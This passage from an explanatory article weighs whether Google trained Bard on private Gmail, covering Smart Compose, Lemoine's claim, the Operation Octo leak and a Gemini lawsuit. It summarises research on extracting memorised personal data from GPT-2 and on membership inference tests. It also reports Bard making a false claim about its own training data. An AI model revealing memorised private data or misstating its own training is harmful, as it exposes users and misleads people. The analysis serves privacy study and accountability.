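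The LaMDA paper by Thoppilan and colleagues is weaker evidence about Bard than about LaMDA. It describes models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, while Google said only that Bard ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA. Willison noted that, as far as he knew, Google had not given a cut-off date for that version's training data. Google could have added new text in the fourteen months between the paper and Bard's launch.

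To fine-tune LaMDA, Google paid crowdworkers to chat with the model and rate its replies. They produced 6,400 conversations for improving quality, 8,000 for safety and 4,000 for factual accuracy. Google also reused 800,000 conversational turns selected from the pretraining text. None of this was email, but Google may have fine-tuned Bard on other material.

One detail of LaMDA's fine-tuning may help explain Bard's mistake. Crowdworkers taught the model to look up facts by researching its claims and correcting them. They skipped claims about any character the model was playing, such as having baked three cakes, because it was harmless for those to be made up. After a single opening line, LaMDA answered questions as Mount Everest and mentioned "my people that work here". If Bard inherited this training, it may have treated a statement about its own dataset as a claim about a character, which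 it didn't need to look up. This is a guess, but it fits Bard's failure to find the published list.

### Smart Compose and Lemoine's claim

Google did train Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-finishing feature, on private email. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of about 8 billion English messages that users wrote, and another 9 billion in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Google trained the model on 80% of these and kept the rest for testing. It also used subject lines, dates and the messages that people were answering as training data. For each user, Google trained a second, much simpler model on that person's sent mail.

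Chen and colleagues limited what the main model could learn about individual people. Their software replaced names, email addresses, phone numbers and rare words with placeholders, and it removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted messages. The English model's vocabulary was the 50,000 most frequent words. Nobody on the project could look at the emails. The team also ran tests to check that the model had memorised only common phrases used by several people.

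Blake Lemoine based his case against Google's denial on this feature. In the tweet that MacKinnon quotes, Lemoine wrote that the LaMDA engine behind Bard also powered autocomplete and automatic replies in Gmail, "so ... yeah Bard's training data includes Gmail." He added that Google had worked hard to stop LaMDA from giving out personal information.

The 2019 version of Smart Compose was not LaMDA. The models that Chen and colleagues tested had between 78 million and 507 million parameters, while the smallest LaMDA model in the 2022 paper had 2 billion. The team preferred a small model of an older design for the live service because 90% of suggestions had to appear within 60 milliseconds. Google may have moved Gmail to LaMDA later, and Lemoine, who had worked on testing LaMDA at Google, could have heard about it.

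Even so, his conclusion doesn't follow. A company can copy a pretrained model, fine-tune the copy on email for use in Gmail, and leave the original unchanged. Bard would have learned from email only if Google had built it from the email-trained copy or had included email in the pretraining text that both models shared. The published list is evidence against email in the shared text, at least for the 2022 models. MacKinnon made the claim sound stronger by reporting that Bard was built on the foundations of Smart Compose, when Lemoine had tweeted only that LaMDA was in Gmail.

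### Willison's reasons for doubting that Google used email

Willison had argued that Google would not have wanted email in Bard's training data, because researchers have to read samples of the text to filter out the worst of it, and Google tightly controls which employees can see users' mail. He also thought a chatbot revealing one user's private life to another would be a public relations catastrophe.

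The access rules were not a complete barrier, since Google had trained Smart Compose on billions of messages that its developers couldn't read. But the method worked because the product was narrow. Removing every name and rare word does little harm to a feature that suggests phrases like "Look forward to seeing you." A chatbot has to write about particular people, places and products, so the same filtering would remove much of what made the email useful. Willison's point about access still has some force, but it is weaker than he suggested.

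His point about leaks is stronger, because researchers had already shown that language models can reproduce their training data. But it isn't decisive either, because Google now accepts some of this risk. Its current terms let it train on excerpts from Gmail accounts that people connect to Gemini.

### When a model reproduces its training text

A chatbot can produce a false claim that it was trained on private email. Output that reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a private email is much better evidence of such training, because the same words are very unlikely to appear by chance. Researchers call it memorisation when a model stores training passages closely enough to reproduce them.

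In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, would reproduce text from its training data. They chose GPT-2 partly because it was trained on public web pages, so they would not expose anything secret. They picked 1,800 samples of its output that looked memorised, and OpenAI searched the training data and confirmed 604 of them. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One of the 604 was a random 36-character identifier that appeared in only one training document.

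The other 1,196 samples are just as relevant to Bard. Researchers had selected them as likely copies of training text, but a search of the training data did not confirm that they were. GPT-2 also mixed memorized text with errors. It reproduced the facts of a real 2013 murder but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer, which shows that an output can contain training text and still be false.

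Neither Crawford nor MacKinnon got Bard to reproduce an actual email, but this is only weak evidence that Google hadn't used any. Carlini and colleagues looked at web addresses that occurred different numbers of times within one training document. GPT-2 could reproduce those that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the listed ones that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version of GPT-2 reproduced only the most frequent address, and only with extra help. A model could learn from millions of emails that each occurred once and never repeat a recognisable line from most of them.

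### What would count as proof

Researchers have also used membership inference tests to try to show that a model was trained on a text without getting it to reproduce the text. They measure how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it should predict text from its training data unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests can't provide convincing proof against a commercial model.

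Their objection is about false alarms. If a model predicts someone's email very well, an investigator can't tell whether that is suspicious without knowing how well the same model would have predicted the email had it not been trained on it. Only the company could train that second model, and at great expense. Outsiders lacked the same comparison for Bard's answers about Gmail.

Investigators have looked for substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each:

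- Some compare the text with newer text from after the model's training ended. But newer emails mention newer events and products, which makes them harder to predict whether or not the model learned from the older ones.
- Others choose the comparison texts more carefully to remove such differences. This helps, but the resulting test detects little and works for few kinds of text.
- Others compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But other websites may quote the published version, so a model can learn its wording without training on the article itself.

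Other websites rarely quote private email, so the problem with published articles matters less for email. But an investigator would still need comparison messages that differed from the real message only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is the reproduction of a substantial passage. Another is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an owner adds to text before releasing it and can later test for. The third is a canary, a random string planted in the text. A newspaper, for example, could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later rates the real number as more likely than nearly all the alternatives, it probably saw that number in training. When there are N possible numbers and the test requires the real one to rank among the top k, the chance of a false alarm is:

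false alarm rate ≤ k / N

If the model was not trained on the owner's number, the chance that it would rank in the top 1,000 of a billion possible numbers is at most one in a million. This can be calculated without retraining the model because the owner chose the number at random and the model's developers had no other way to learn it.

A Gmail user could plant such numbers in messages, but only before Google collected the text. The user would also need to see the probabilities that the model assigns to different numbers, which Bard's chat page didn't show. And if Google cleaned the mail as it did for Smart Compose, its software might replace the number with a placeholder. The test would then come back negative even if Google had trained on the message.

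### The Operation Octo case

In August 2026, a game developer reported what looked like private text in the output of Google's AI. The developer works alone as Klub Kofta Studio and makes the tower defence game Operation Octo. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026), a player on the game's server on Discord, a chat service, was asking Google's AI about the game. Android Authority's *Google's AI Search seemingly leaked unreleased game content* (2026) adds that the player was asking "silly" questions for fun, and that some answers contained surprisingly obscure details. At the developer's request, the player asked about future content. The AI's answer included the name "Vantage Tripod", which belonged to a character the developer had not announced.

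The developer wrote on Reddit that the name was not in the game's files and that, "as far as I know", it existed digitally only in a private Google Doc. It is less clear how many people knew the name. Android Authority reports that the developer had never shared it publicly, while the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Google AI leaks "scarily accurate and very specific" game detail* quotes the developer as having never told anyone. TechSpot's headline presented it as fact that the private document was the only source. TechRadar's *One indie game dev is convinced Gemini just leaked information* was more cautious, calling the situation "far from clear-cut".

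Google told the games site Polygon that it does not scan private Workspace content, including Docs, to train its foundational AI models. It added that search engines may index a publicly shared document if someone has posted the link where their crawlers can find it. Google did not mention the exception in its own terms for people who connect Workspace to Gemini or Search. Its answer was also about training, but the AI could have revealed the name without being trained on the document.

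Google's AI Search can look up pages while it answers. If the document, or anything else containing the name, was publicly reachable, the AI could have found the name there. A Google Doc may still feel private to its owner even when anyone with the link can open it. Google's reply points towards this explanation, but Google did not say in it that this document had been public or that it had found the document in its index.

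Training on the document is a less likely explanation. Google would have had to collect the document after the developer wrote down the name, train a model on it against its stated policy, and use that model in Search. The model would also have had to memorise a name that probably occurred only a few times. This is unlikely but not impossible, because models far larger than GPT-2 may memorise rarer text than GPT-2 did.

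The AI may also have guessed. "Vantage" suits a tower that watches over a battlefield, and "Tripod" suits a game whose title suggests eight legs. An exact match on both words would still be a striking coincidence, though less so if the AI had offered many names. The developer chose the name for its meaning, so nobody can calculate the odds as they could for a random nine-digit number. Two words are also far shorter than the long passages that Zhang and colleagues have in mind.

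Asking the AI again can no longer settle the matter. Android Authority found that the AI's answers drew on the Reddit post once it had spread. If the AI gives the name "Vantage Tripod" today, it may only be repeating the complaint. The developer's record of who could open the document and the player's original conversation, with any links the AI displayed, would be better evidence. Google could also check which pages its AI had retrieved for those answers.

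### A lawsuit over Gemini's access to email

OpenAI's search of GPT-2's training data gave Carlini and colleagues an answer they could not have got from the model alone. A similar search of Bard's training data would largely answer Crawford's question, but outsiders would need Google's cooperation or a court order to get one.

Two Google users filed a proposed class action in 2025 over Gemini's access to email, not over what Google used to train Bard. They claimed that Google had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, letting it track private communications without consent. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), Google replied that they had not identified any specific message that Gemini had accessed. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case, Thele v. Google, on 7 July 2026 and gave the users 21 days to amend their complaint.

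Wise did not decide whether Gemini had accessed the users' email. In a 2026 post on the blog Inside Class Actions, the lawyer Vivian Wen explains that federal courts require people who sue to show a concrete harm. The users had listed kinds of financial and medical information that Gemini "could have" accessed, but not what it had accessed. They also could not get an order against future tracking, because they could turn the feature off.

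This requirement is hard for people outside Google to meet. Google's records would show what Gemini had read, but people who sue usually get such records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. Wise mentioned targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions as signs that the users might have noticed. A Gemini answer containing details found only in someone's email would be a clearer sign that Gemini had read the email, though not that Google had trained on it.

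After the dismissal, MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that Gmail users had filed an amended complaint. The summary doesn't name the case, but the allegations match those in the dismissed case. The users again accuse Google of secretly letting Gemini scan their emails, messages and video chats, and of presenting the feature as a choice while turning it on by default.
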